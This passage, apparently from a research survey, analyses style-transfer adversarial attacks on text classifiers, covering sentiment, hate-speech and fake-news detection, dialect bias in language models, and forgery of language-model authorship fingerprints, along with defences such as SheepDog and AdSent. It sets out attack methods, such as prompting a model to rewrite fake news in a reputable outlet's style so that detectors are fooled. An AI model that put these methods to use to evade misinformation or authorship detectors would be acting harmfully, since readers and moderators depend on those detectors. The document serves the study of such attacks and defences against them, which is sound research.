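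Qi and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of altered reviews that the annotators flagged with the share of flagged reviews that were altered. A perfect score is 100. They give one score for the altered reviews and another for the normal ones, and only one set of counts is consistent with both scores.

| What the attacker planted | Altered reviews caught, of 40 | Normal reviews wrongly accused, of 160 | F1 for altered reviews |
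|---|---|---|---|
| Rare letter strings such as "cf" | 35 | 7 | 85.4 |
| The sentence "I watch this movie" | 35 | 9 | 83.3 |
| Biblical style, using STRAP | 4 | 9 | 15.1 |

The annotators flagged four of the 40 reviews restyled in a biblical style (10%) and nine of the normal reviews (under 6%), so they were only slightly more likely to suspect a restyled review than a normal one.

This is strong evidence that the rewrites read naturally, but it doesn't show that they are valid, because nobody asked these annotators what the reviews meant. The two studies also used different reviews. These annotators saw rewrites in a biblical style that no classifier had filtered, while the validity raters saw successful attacks in any of five styles. The two results therefore can't be combined to show that StyleAdv's rewrites both fool the classifier and go unnoticed by people.

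The detection rate may be low partly because STRAP's biblical style is faint. In a study by You and Lowd, Llama 3 rewrote SST-2 reviews, and seven native English speakers rated the results. They labelled the sentiment, scored how close each rewrite was in meaning to the original from 1 to 5, and tried to pick out altered texts from a mixture.

| Llama 3 rewrites of film reviews | Sentiment matched the label | Similarity of meaning | Altered texts missed |
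|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 100% | 3.91 | 93.6% |
| Tweet | 100% | 3.83 | 54.3% |
| Bible | 86.7% | 3.69 | 36.4% |

In this test, people missed only about a third of the biblical rewrites, compared with nine in ten in the earlier one. Their task was easier in some ways, because half the texts were altered, compared with a fifth in the earlier test, and they had already done a practice round and two other tasks with similar material. But they missed almost all the plain paraphrases under the same conditions, so they were reacting to the style. Reviews that imitate the Bible well look out of place among ordinary ones. An attacker who wants to escape notice therefore has reason to prefer a weak imitation, which is also a weaker test of whether style fools classifiers.

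The sentiment column can't be compared with StyleAdv's 49.5%, because You and Lowd's prompts, like the earlier ones for GPT-3.5, specified the sentiment. The samples were also tiny. The 86.7% for the Bible style is 13 texts out of 15, so it differs from the 93% for unaltered reviews by about one text.

SCPN rewrites fared much worse in the same study, with a sentiment match of 17.7%. You and Lowd blame lost content and bad grammar. The way they chose planted reviews may also have contributed, because they favoured those that a clean classifier was most likely to get wrong. Gupta and colleagues did not select in this way, and 62% of their SCPN rewrites kept the label.

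### Where raters disagree

Krishna and colleagues report that their workers found the Shakespeare pairs harder to judge than the formality pairs, presumably because they knew the archaic language less well. Chance-corrected agreement between workers ranged from 0.13 to 0.45 across the experiments, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The workers agreed more when a rewrite was plainly not a paraphrase, as with many of the older systems' outputs, than when it came close to being one, as some of STRAP's did.

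Raters can agree well when the differences are clear. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Pauli and colleagues, reports agreement of 0.768 on a similar scale about whether restyled sentences kept their content. However, that test set included deliberate errors, and errors in imitation verse are seldom as clear.

More recent ratings do not fill the gap. Shin and colleagues (2026) had people rate seven systems on general similarity of content, but did not ask them whether the original label still applied. There is also no agreed way to ask this. In 2021, Briakou and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on style transfer and found that the procedures for human evaluation were vaguely described and not standardised. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how to detect machine-written Russian, still relies on that survey.

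A majority vote can hide this kind of uncertainty. Suppose two of three annotators read STRAP's "I have a sick regard" as hostile and the third read it as fond. The sentence would count as a valid rewrite of a hostile review, just as it would if all three had found it obviously hostile.

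## Whether style is independent of the label

Nobody rated StyleAdv's rewrites of hate speech or news. The case that those rewrites kept their labels rests on a general claim by Qi and colleagues, that style is "naturally irrelevant to most NLP tasks" (tasks in natural language processing). "Irrelevant" can mean at least three things:

- The definition of the label leaves style out.
- Style and label are uncorrelated in the data, so knowing a text's style is no help in guessing its label.
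- Restyling a text does not change the label that people give it. Researchers call this property invariance.

An adversarial example requires invariance, meaning that its true label stays the same after the text is restyled. Testing for invariance means restyling texts and paying people to label them. Reading a definition or calculating a correlation is easier, but neither can replace the human labels.

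### Definition, correlation and invariance

Take 1,000 news articles, and call an article fake if its main claim is false.

| | Sensational | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 400 | 100 |
| Real | 100 | 400 |

Style is not part of the label's definition, and restyling an article doesn't change its label, because a false report is still false in any tone. But style and label are strongly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.6. A classifier that used only style, labeling sensational articles fake and the rest real, would get 800 of the 1,000 articles right.

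Now suppose someone swaps every article's style, so that sensational articles become sober and sober ones sensational. The same classifier gets 200 right, or 20%, and those are the articles it got wrong before. It misclassifies all 800 that it had classified correctly. Attacks start from correctly classified texts, so an attacker would report a flip rate of 100%, and every flip would be a real mistake.

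Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, builds the same pattern into invented restaurant reviews. Favourable reviews of pizza and unfavourable reviews of sushi each have probability (1 + *α*)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − *α*)/4. Setting *α* to 0.6 gives the proportions in the table. Changing "the pizza" to "the sushi" in a review does not change its verdict, although the food predicts the verdict across the whole set. The correlation is fragile because *α* would change sign among reviewers who prefer sushi.

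A lack of correlation doesn't prove invariance either. In another version of the model, each review affirms or denies an adjective, as in "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing". If half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negation, neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the verdict, but changing either one reverses it.

Style can be statistically independent of the label even when changing the style changes the label. For example, a classifier might be trained on letters to judges and texts to friends to decide whether a message suits its recipient. If half the messages of each kind are formal and half informal, formality alone does not predict the label. But the label depends on whether the formality suits the recipient, so changing the formality of any message would flip its label.

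People can also respond to style when the definition of a label gives them no reason to. A speaker's dialect, for example, has no bearing on whether an alibi is true. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by King and colleagues in which a Black speaker gave an alibi. People found the speaker less trustworthy and more criminal when the alibi was in African American English than when it was in standardized American English.

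Conversely, a label can stay the same after restyling even when style is part of its definition. Suppose a website's rules count a post as abusive if it swears or makes a threat. If every abusive post on the site happens to contain a threat, removing only the swearing changes no labels.

A restyling attack is what *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. The tester changes a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label and checks whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) formalizes the requirement behind such tests, that a classifier's prediction should stay the same when only the chosen property differs. This requirement is useful only if the analyst's belief is right, and Eisenstein argues that determining this requires knowledge of the particular task.

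### News topics and film reviews

The tasks that researchers have attacked by rewriting differ on all three points.

| Task | Does the definition leave style out? | Does style correlate with the label? | Does a faithful restyling keep the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | Yes | Probably a little | Nearly always |
| Sentiment | Mostly | Yes | Usually, if the only labels are positive and negative |
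| Hate speech | On paper | Yes, for some dialects | Not if an essential slur goes or the apparent speaker changes |
| Authorship | Yes | Yes, style is much of the evidence | Disputed |
| Bot detection | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the text may no longer reveal it |

Topic is the label most nearly independent of style. A report of a cup final is about sport in any register, and sports writers and financial writers probably differ far more in vocabulary than in syntax. When style transfer does change the topic label, it is usually because content was lost, as when STRAP dropped the word "carbon" from a sentence about a machine.

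Whether style is independent of the label depends partly on the choice of labels. AG's News has categories for world, sports, business, and science and technology. If it also had one for religion, the phrase "the lord", which STRAP tends to add to biblical rewrites, would be some evidence for changing the label, for both readers and classifiers.

Sentiment is less clearly separate from style. Qi and colleagues define style as independent of meaning, citing a 1987 article by Eduard Hovy. But Hovy later co-wrote *Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2019), which includes sentiment in its benchmark of 15 styles, along with offence, politeness, formality and sarcasm. Its sentiment data come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. StyleAdv rewrote film reviews from the same treebank, but it requires a change of style to preserve sentiment.

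Kang and Hovy studied which styles occur together. They trained a classifier on all the datasets, ran it on a million tweets and measured how strongly its predictions were associated. They also steered GPT-2 towards pairs of styles and had three people score each output from 1 to 5 on how well it showed the requested styles.

| Combination | Association in tweets | Human score for generated text |
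|---|---|---|
| Positive and polite | 0.58 | 3.11 |
| Positive and impolite | 0.21 | 2.45 |
| Negative and polite | 0.17 | 2.52 |
| Negative and impolite | 0.63 | 2.89 |

Polite criticism and rude praise were both rarer in the tweets and harder to generate. Kang and Hovy call the resulting problem "style drift", in which changing one style also changes another. A system that makes a hostile review more courteous may therefore also make it less hostile.

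The association scores are better read as a ranking than as ordinary correlations, which would normally turn negative when "impolite" replaced "polite". They also describe the predictions of a classifier that was unreliable outside its training data. Its F1 score for formality fell from 89.9 on the formality dataset's own test set to 35.0 on 500 texts that people had labelled for all 15 styles. Its score for politeness fell less, from 71.2 to 64.4. Kang and Hovy found similar tendencies in the human labels, but the sample was too small for statistical significance.

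Register can affect how strong a verdict sounds as well as whether it sounds positive or negative. "I hated every minute" and "It did not wholly succeed in holding my attention" might come from two people who disliked a film equally. Some readers will read the formal version as mild disappointment, and others as an understatement harsher than plain abuse. With only two labels, both sentences are negative. On the five-grade scale that Kassem and Saad included in their attacks, a reader could reasonably grade them differently, so a restyling can be valid for one version of the sentiment task and invalid for another.

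Irony is more dangerous because it can reverse the label. "What a triumph" might be sincere in a plain review and sarcastic in a tweet, and a system that copies the words into a new register may lose the cues readers need to tell which is meant. Kang and Hovy's annotators agreed well about sentiment (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about sarcasm (0.38). Raters would probably also disagree about whether an ironic rewrite is valid.

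### Hate speech and the apparent speaker

In hate speech, one word can carry both the style and the content. A slur belongs to a coarse register, and it also expresses contempt for a group. Sometimes the rest of the sentence would be hateful without it, as when a writer uses a slur while demanding that a group lose its rights. Replacing the slur with the group's ordinary name then changes the register and keeps the label. But if someone uses a slur to say only that the new neighbours are members of the group, the slur is the only hateful part, and replacing it also changes the label to non-hateful.

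*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to a label from features on which the label partly depends, a distinction that applies to style. The paper argues that partial dependence is more common in language tasks, and that a classifier should not be invariant to features of this kind. For example, a classifier that ignored slurs would resist some restyling attacks but miss a lot of hate speech.

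Coarse words do not always attack anyone, though. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of harmless phrases on Perspective, a public tool that scores comments for toxicity. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, scored 95%.

Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. In a set of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". They trained a classifier on these tweets. Among tweets that annotators had not found offensive, it labeled 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

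The classifier's overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. Annotators had presumably labeled most of those tweets "offensive", so a classifier that relied on dialect would usually match their labels. Similarly, a classifier can score 80% on the 1,000 articles using style alone.

The correlation between dialect and label depends on the label. It was −0.06 for "hate speech" in the same data and 0.14 for "hateful" in a second set of about 100,000 tweets. Dialect correlated much more strongly with the broader categories of offensive and abusive language. Hate is defined narrowly in the forum data used in the StyleAdv experiments, so those data may contain less of this bias.

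Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about dialect or race changed annotators' ratings. They collected five ratings of each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time with no added information, 33.1% when shown the dialect and 30.1% when told to consider race.

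The tweets were the same in every condition, so the raters were partly judging who was speaking. It is therefore hard to say whether the true label changes when a program rewrites a sentence in another group's dialect. The rewrite suggests a different speaker, and a word that one group has reclaimed can be an insult when anyone else uses it. The experiment also doesn't show which condition produced the correct labels. Three quarters of the raters were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

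Later work suggests that raters' own views also matter. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A majority vote among such annotators could depend on dialect even if the written guidelines never mentioned it.

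Classifiers may not need dialect cues to detect hate speech. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to detect toxic sentences while suppressing cues to African American English. It wrongly flagged substantially fewer tweets in that dialect and lost little accuracy on hate speech. Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, found bias against expressions from the dialect in both toxicity and sentiment tools.

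Language models used as classifiers can also change their answers when the dialect changes. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, in five dialects each. Llama-3-8B gave different answers to different versions of some sentences. But the rewriting was crude. "I would put it back in after the procedure" became "Ah'ma put it back in, fo sho, after dat procedure, ya hear me?" A reader could find that offensive as mockery of Black speakers, in which case a changed answer would not be a mistake.

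### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann and colleagues avoided bad imitations by starting with 2,019 real tweets in African American English, which they used together with human translations into standardized American English. In one pair, the writer is happy to wake from bad dreams because "they be feelin too real", or "they feel too real" in the translation. The researchers placed each version in a prompt like "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that 12 language models gave to possible next words. The models associated the dialect with words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty".

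In a second experiment, the models had to decide hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. They chose conviction for 68.7% of texts in African American English and 62.1% of texts in standardized English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the standardized English texts. These figures combine the translated pairs with a separate set of unpaired tweets. Topics in the unpaired set may differ between the dialects, so the gaps do not measure the effect of dialect alone. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results.

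Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to any unusual English, and concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against all departures from standard English could adequately explain the results. Single features of the dialect, such as "finna", which marks the immediate future, were enough to evoke the stereotypes.

This is clearer evidence of a fault than the toxicity results, because no sensible definition of guilt includes dialect. King's experiment suggests that people would make a similar mistake, so a model could match the majority of human raters and still be wrong.

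*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested the later models Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 on the same 2,019 pairs. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets separately, the standardized English versions scored better on nearly every trait, though most differences were small to moderate. The gaps mostly widened when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by about 52%.

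When rating the tweets separately, all three models showed their largest gaps on articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and their smallest on determination. Articulation and sophistication are partly qualities of language, so their ratings cannot be wholly independent of style. A lower score for intelligence is harder to justify, since both tweets express the same thought.

Naming the dialect had made Sap's human raters more lenient, but it did not reliably reduce the models' gaps. It increased the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model in side-by-side comparisons, and reduced them for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama with separate ratings.

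Some of the bias may begin before anyone trains a model to make judgments. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automatic filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American English from training text. The dialect makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections.

### When style is the evidence

Authorship detection tries to establish where a text came from, and style is much of the evidence. If an attacker removes that evidence, the classifier will fail, but so might a perfect reader, because a thoroughly paraphrased essay may contain nothing that identifies its original author. Sentiment differs mainly in that it can survive a change of style. A person who sees only the biblical version of a hostile review can still tell that it is hostile, so a classifier that calls it favourable has missed something in the text.

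It is also unclear whether a paraphrased text keeps its original label. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to tell apart seven authors, one human and six language models, and then tested them on texts that other programs had paraphrased up to three times. On news articles, one paraphrase by ChatGPT cut the F1 score from 0.72 to 0.26, with the original writer counted as the author. The score was 0.65 with ChatGPT counted as the author of its own paraphrases.

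The two scores are for the same texts and differ only in who counts as the author. If it is the original writer, paraphrasing is a highly effective attack, but if it is ChatGPT, the classifier was mostly right. Tripto and colleagues note that studies of evasion usually assume that the original writer remains the author after paraphrasing, while studies that build collections of machine-written text often assume the opposite. They conclude that who counts as the author should depend on the purpose of the task. A teacher checking for plagiarism and a company looking for machine-written reviews could reasonably answer differently.

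Classifiers that depended more on style also lost more performance. Averaged over all seven datasets, a fine-tuned BERT fell from 0.77 to 0.33 after one ChatGPT paraphrase. A simpler model based on word counts, which reflect subject matter more directly, fell from 0.61 to 0.35.

Forgery avoids part of the dispute about authorship. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT to summarise the same documents. Classifiers identified the right model for 85.9% of the unaltered summaries. The researchers then trained a small rewriting model, based on Google's Gemma, to make one model's summary pass for another's. The training used a larger model with written rules for each pair of models. One rule for turning GPT's style into Gemini's adds words such as "this" and "also", and another splits long sentences.

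The classifiers attributed the rewrites to the chosen model 60.8% of the time on average, and 70.2% of the time for news. The best earlier method averaged 33.1%. Unlike StyleAdv, the attack produced a single rewrite of each text and did not query the classifiers it was tested on. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, compared with 64% to 70% for the others.

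Suppose Gemma rewrites a summary by Claude and a classifier attributes it to GPT. The content came from Claude and the final wording from Gemma, so the classifier is wrong whichever of them counts as the author. A successful forgery is therefore a clearer error than a failure to name the original source. However, Gemma was not among the classifiers' four possible answers. When Yuan and colleagues added a larger Gemma model as a fifth option, success on news fell from 70.2% to 41.4%. Adding a Qwen model reduced it to 48.0%, while adding human writers made almost no difference. The rewrites may have kept some traces common to smaller open models. Automatic measures suggested that the rewrites were about as faithful to the source documents as those from the best earlier methods, but Yuan and colleagues report no human ratings.

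For bots, the true label is easier to settle because it belongs to the account, which stays automated however its posts are written. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested how much worse a detector performs when bots change their writing, using data on 2,432 Twitter accounts, 1,045 of them bots. One classifier used 12 measurements of the text in an account's profile and a single tweet, such as length and the number of links. Another used 24 measurements that did not depend on the tweet, including the account's age and number of followers.

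The scores below give the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is chance.

| | Text-based classifier | Account-history classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.842 | 0.981 |
| Bot tweets edited to resemble human ones | 0.785 | 0.981 |
| Text measurements replaced with human-like values | 0.466 | 0.981 |

A program made the edits without using a language model. It limited the links, hashtags and mentions, and tidied up capital letters and repeated punctuation. A capable rewriting system would therefore probably cause a larger loss than the one in the second row. The result in the last row was almost certain in advance, since the classifier can't tell bots from humans when both have the same measurements. The account-history scores could not have changed, because that classifier used nothing from the tweets.

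Katyal's edited tweets meet the formal definition of an adversarial example, since the label is unchanged and the prediction can be wrong. But the edits remove the evidence from the text, so a detector cannot be trained to find it there. Katyal recommends relying mainly on account history, which provides different evidence but does not make the text classifier more robust. For a sentiment classifier, the evidence is still in the sentence, so better training might help.

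### Why flip rates follow a different order

StyleAdv flipped 58% to 90% of news topic predictions, depending on the classifier, but only 31% to 59% of hate speech predictions. If independence from style protected a classifier, topic labels should have been the hardest to flip and hate speech labels the easiest. The news labels and their relation to style were the same for all three classifiers, so the differences between classifiers on that task must have another cause.

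Whether style is independent of the label determines whether a flipped prediction is a mistake, but it does not directly affect how often predictions flip. Several differences between the tasks could explain why flips are more common on some than on others. News items have four labels and hate speech has two, so random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time on news and 50% on hate speech. Most sentences in the hate speech data are clean, and a classifier that has seen few hateful examples may need strong evidence before it calls a clean sentence hateful. When a sentence is hateful, a slur that survives the paraphrase may keep the prediction from changing, as Qi and colleagues suspected.

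News items are also about twice as long, which gives STRAP more chances to damage them. In the rewrites that fooled BERT, a grammar checker found an average of 3.1 errors per news item and 1.3 per hate speech sentence. Some of those news items may have lost the names and technical terms that identified their topic. A classifier trained only on news prose may also handle scripture or song lyrics badly because it has never seen them.

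Human ratings of the news rewrites would help separate these explanations. If nine in ten of the rewrites that changed BERT's prediction kept their topic, StyleAdv would have produced valid adversarial examples for about 53% of the news items that BERT classified correctly. That would exceed the 45% for film reviews, even though the raw flip rate for news was far lower.

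## Style as evidence in fake news detection

A classifier could score 80% on the 1,000 invented news articles described earlier just by labeling the sensational ones fake. Detectors trained on actual articles can use a similar shortcut. The detectors discussed here receive only an article's text, so they cannot consult other sources. Unless they learned the relevant facts in training, they can judge an article only by its subject and style.

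### Why detectors learn style

One argument for treating style as evidence comes from the Undeutsch hypothesis, a 1967 idea from forensic psychology that memories of real experiences differ in content and quality from imagined events. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) looked for a similar difference in news, using 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked, from three mainstream, three left-wing and three right-wing publishers. Their classifier relied on stylistic features such as common function words, short sequences of characters and readability scores. It distinguished hyperpartisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 score of 0.78, and satire from both with a score of 0.81, but its score for fake news was only 0.46.

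The style of these articles indicated the kind of publisher much better than it indicated falsehood. Falsehood was still linked to the kind of publisher, since 291 of the 299 articles that the journalists found wholly or partly false came from hyperpartisan publishers. But a detector that labeled every hyperpartisan article fake would also mislabel 458 articles that the journalists had rated mostly true.

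The way researchers collect articles can tie style even more closely to the label. *FakeNewsNet* (Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues, 2018) introduced two datasets that many later studies use. PolitiFact, which covers politics, takes both its fake and its real stories from fact-checkers' verdicts. GossipCop, which covers celebrities, uses stories rated by the fact-checking site of the same name, but the site had rated almost 90% of its stories closer to fake than to real. To get more real ones, Shu and colleagues collected articles from the entertainment site E! Online and counted all of them as real. A detector could therefore do well on GossipCop by recognising E! Online's style, without learning anything about accuracy.

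Detectors do use style as a shortcut. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, sorted articles so that one style appeared mostly in fake news in the training data and mostly in real news in the test data. Compared with a random selection of the same size, this lowered the accuracy of a DeBERTa detector from 92.9% to 85.7% on PolitiFact and from 82.5% to 70.0% on GossipCop. Across 16 datasets, accuracy fell on eight, stayed the same on five and rose on three, so the strength of the shortcut depends on the data.

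Wan and colleagues then made the link between tone and label artificially strong by having Llama 3 rewrite the articles in a formal or informal tone. When they reversed the pairing, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 8.8%. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so BERT must have learned to classify by tone. In a similar test with positive and negative sentiment, training on news labelled real or fake made DeBERTa better at classifying sentiment in other datasets, including SST-2, the film reviews that StyleAdv attacked.

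### Fake news as CNN, real news as a tabloid

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, used this dependence on style to attack detectors. They prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite each test article "using the style of" a named publisher. The rewritten fake articles imitated CNN or The New York Times, and the rewritten real ones imitated one of two tabloids, the National Enquirer or The Sun. Pairing each reputable publisher with each tabloid gives four versions of every test set.

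Unlike StyleAdv, this attack makes one rewrite of each article and never queries the detector, so repeated tries cannot inflate the result.

The attack covered PolitiFact, GossipCop and a third dataset, Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), which is mostly political. Half the articles in each are real.

| | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 450 | 7,916 | 7,500 |
| Articles in the test set | 90 | 1,584 | 1,500 |
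| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5, given only a question | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B, given only a question | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

The lower three rows give the macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for real and fake articles, before and after the attack that imitates CNN and the National Enquirer. The largest loss is 38 points, by LLaMA2-13B on LUN. On a balanced test set, random guessing scores about 50 and giving the same answer every time scores 33.3. All three of LLaMA2's scores under attack are below 33.3, so if it always gave an answer, it classified fewer than half the articles correctly.

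RoBERTa lost 30 points on LUN but only three on GossipCop, where the two language models without task training lost 17 and 28. A plausible reason is that GossipCop's real and fake articles are both celebrity news, so a gossipy style was a poor guide to the label in RoBERTa's training data. The other two models probably associated tabloid prose with falsehood in general. RoBERTa's small loss also suggests that E! Online's house style was a weaker cue than the dataset's construction could have made it, or that the style survived the rewriting.

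The choice of tabloid mattered far more than the choice of reputable outlet. On LUN, replacing CNN with The New York Times changed RoBERTa's score by about one point, from 52.5 to 53.6, while replacing the National Enquirer with The Sun raised it to 68.3. The fake articles are identical in the tabloid comparison, so the 16-point difference comes entirely from the rewriting of real news. The attack is therefore less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because someone spreading false stories has good reason to imitate CNN but little reason to rewrite other people's accurate reports in a tabloid style.

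### Whether the label survived

A fake article rewritten in CNN's style is still fake only if it repeats the original's false claims. Wu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 rather than human raters to check this. They had it extract the central claim from one version of an article and then judge whether that claim followed from the other version.

| | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|
| Original entails the rewrite's claim | 86.2% | 89.2% |
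| Rewrite entails the original's claim | 89.2% | 87.5% |

These figures are weaker support than they look. They cover the objective-tone rewrites that Wu and colleagues generated for training, not the imitations of CNN or the tabloids. The same model also wrote and judged the rewrites. An article could fail either test or both, so the share that failed at least one lies between 14% and 25% for GossipCop and between 12% and 23% for LUN.

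If rewriting changed the correct label of 14% of articles and a detector stayed 82% accurate, scoring it against the old labels would make it appear roughly 0.82 × 0.86 + 0.18 × 0.14 = 73% accurate. RoBERTa's score on LUN fell from 82 to 52, so changed labels at that rate would explain only about a third of the loss. On PolitiFact, the same calculation takes a detector from 87% to 77%, which would explain nearly all of the observed fall to 76. The true rate of changed labels may be well below 14%, since a rewrite can lose part of a claim and still be false, but the PolitiFact result is hard to interpret without human ratings.

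Rewriting a fake story in a sober tone can remove a false claim, as happened in one of the training rewrites. The original, labeled fake in the dataset, has the headline "BREAKING: Obamas Daughter BUSTED By The Cops For Doing This", but its text reports that the Secret Service took Malia Obama away from a noisy party before the police arrived. GPT-3.5's objective version has the headline "Malia Obama's Recent Activities Raise Concerns". It drops the claim that the police caught her, which was the plainest falsehood in the original.

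Other claims became weaker. Photos of her smoking marijuana became photos of her "allegedly" doing so, and "a string of wild behavior" became a series of occasions when her behaviour "has attracted attention". Hedges such as "allegedly" are typical of careful newspapers, but they also change what an article asserts. The rewrite is still hardly fair, since it ends by accusing the family of disregard for the law. But a fact-checker might rate it less harshly than the original, so a detector that changed its answer would not obviously be wrong.

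LUN, the dataset with the largest losses, also has the labels least certain to remain correct after style transfer. Its fake class contains equal numbers of satirical articles, hoaxes and pieces of propaganda. Satire depends partly on style, because exaggeration and deadpan absurdity tell readers that the writer is joking. A satirical article rewritten in the style of The New York Times may lose the joke and become a hoax, so its label would still be correct, though for a different reason. Propaganda is a bigger problem because it can consist of true facts in loaded language, and a sober rewrite may remove what made it unreliable. Conversely, if a reliable report is rewritten in the style of the National Enquirer, a classifier that now labels it unreliable might be right.

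Human annotators found that 91.2% of the rewrites by Wan and colleagues were still as true or false as the originals. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) asked a language model to rewrite PolitiFact articles in a positive, negative or neutral tone without changing the facts. An expert in misinformation compared ten rewrites in each tone with their originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but three of the ten negative ones did not, mostly because the model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that adding emotion to an article is more likely to change the facts than removing it.

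### Training a detector to ignore style

Wu and colleagues also built a defence, a detector called SheepDog. Before training, GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a tone typical of reliable outlets ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and once in a tone typical of unreliable ones ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering"). The detector, a version of RoBERTa, then makes a separate prediction for the original and each rewrite.

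Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first penalises the detector for giving the rewrites different predictions from the original:

*L*(style) = ½ [KL(*ŷ*ᵣ, *ŷ*) + KL(*ŷ*ᵤ, *ŷ*)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A detector could make this loss zero by giving every article the same probabilities, so the second loss penalises wrong predictions for the original article. For the third loss, GPT-3.5 marks each fake training article with whichever of four faults apply, such as false information or a lack of credible sources, and the detector learns to predict those marks too.

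| Macro-F1 under the CNN and National Enquirer attack | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 76.2 | 71.0 | 52.5 |
| SheepDog | 81.0 | 74.5 | 85.6 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites | 76.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 |
| SheepDog without the reasons | 80.7 | 73.7 | 84.8 |

The last two rows come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. Without the rewrites, SheepDog loses almost all of its advantage, while removing the reasons lowers the score by less than a point on each dataset. But the ablation removed the rewrites and the alignment loss together, so it does not show whether the loss is necessary. Adding the rewrites to the training data under their original labels might work just as well.

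On LUN, SheepDog's score also depended on the tone of the unreliable-sounding rewrites. It was about 86 when they were all "sensational" and about 77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". A sensational tone is probably closer to that of the National Enquirer, which the attack used. This suggests that the detector learned to handle particular styles rather than to ignore style in general.

Tahmasebi and colleagues gave every article in the GossipCop test set a neutral tone, and SheepDog's score fell from 77.1 to 39.6. It correctly classified 96% of the fake articles but only 7% of the real ones, which means it labelled nearly everything fake. The drop is surprising because "neutral" was one of the tones used in SheepDog's training. On PolitiFact, the same change lowered its score only from 89.9 to 83.0.

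Tahmasebi and colleagues proposed AdSent, which removes stylistic cues instead of training a detector to ignore them. It rewrites every article in a neutral tone, during both training and use, and gives the detector only the rewritten text. AdSent scored 78.3 on the neutral GossipCop articles, and 85.5 against SheepDog's 81.0 on the CNN and National Enquirer version of PolitiFact. Its detector is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, many times the size of SheepDog's, which may account for much of the difference. The method also depends on the rewriting to preserve every false claim, because the detector cannot use claims that the rewriting removes.

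### Searching for difficult styles

SheepDog's four tones were guesses about what would be useful. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, had a language model search for styles that the current detector handles badly. Their method, AdStyle, repeats the following steps ten times:

1. GPT-3.5 receives a list of earlier rewriting instructions, each with a score for how well the detector coped, and proposes 30 new ones.
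2. It applies each instruction to 30 training articles, and the detector classifies the results.
3. AdStyle selects three instructions that confuse the detector, preserve meaning in GPT-3.5's judgment and differ from one another.
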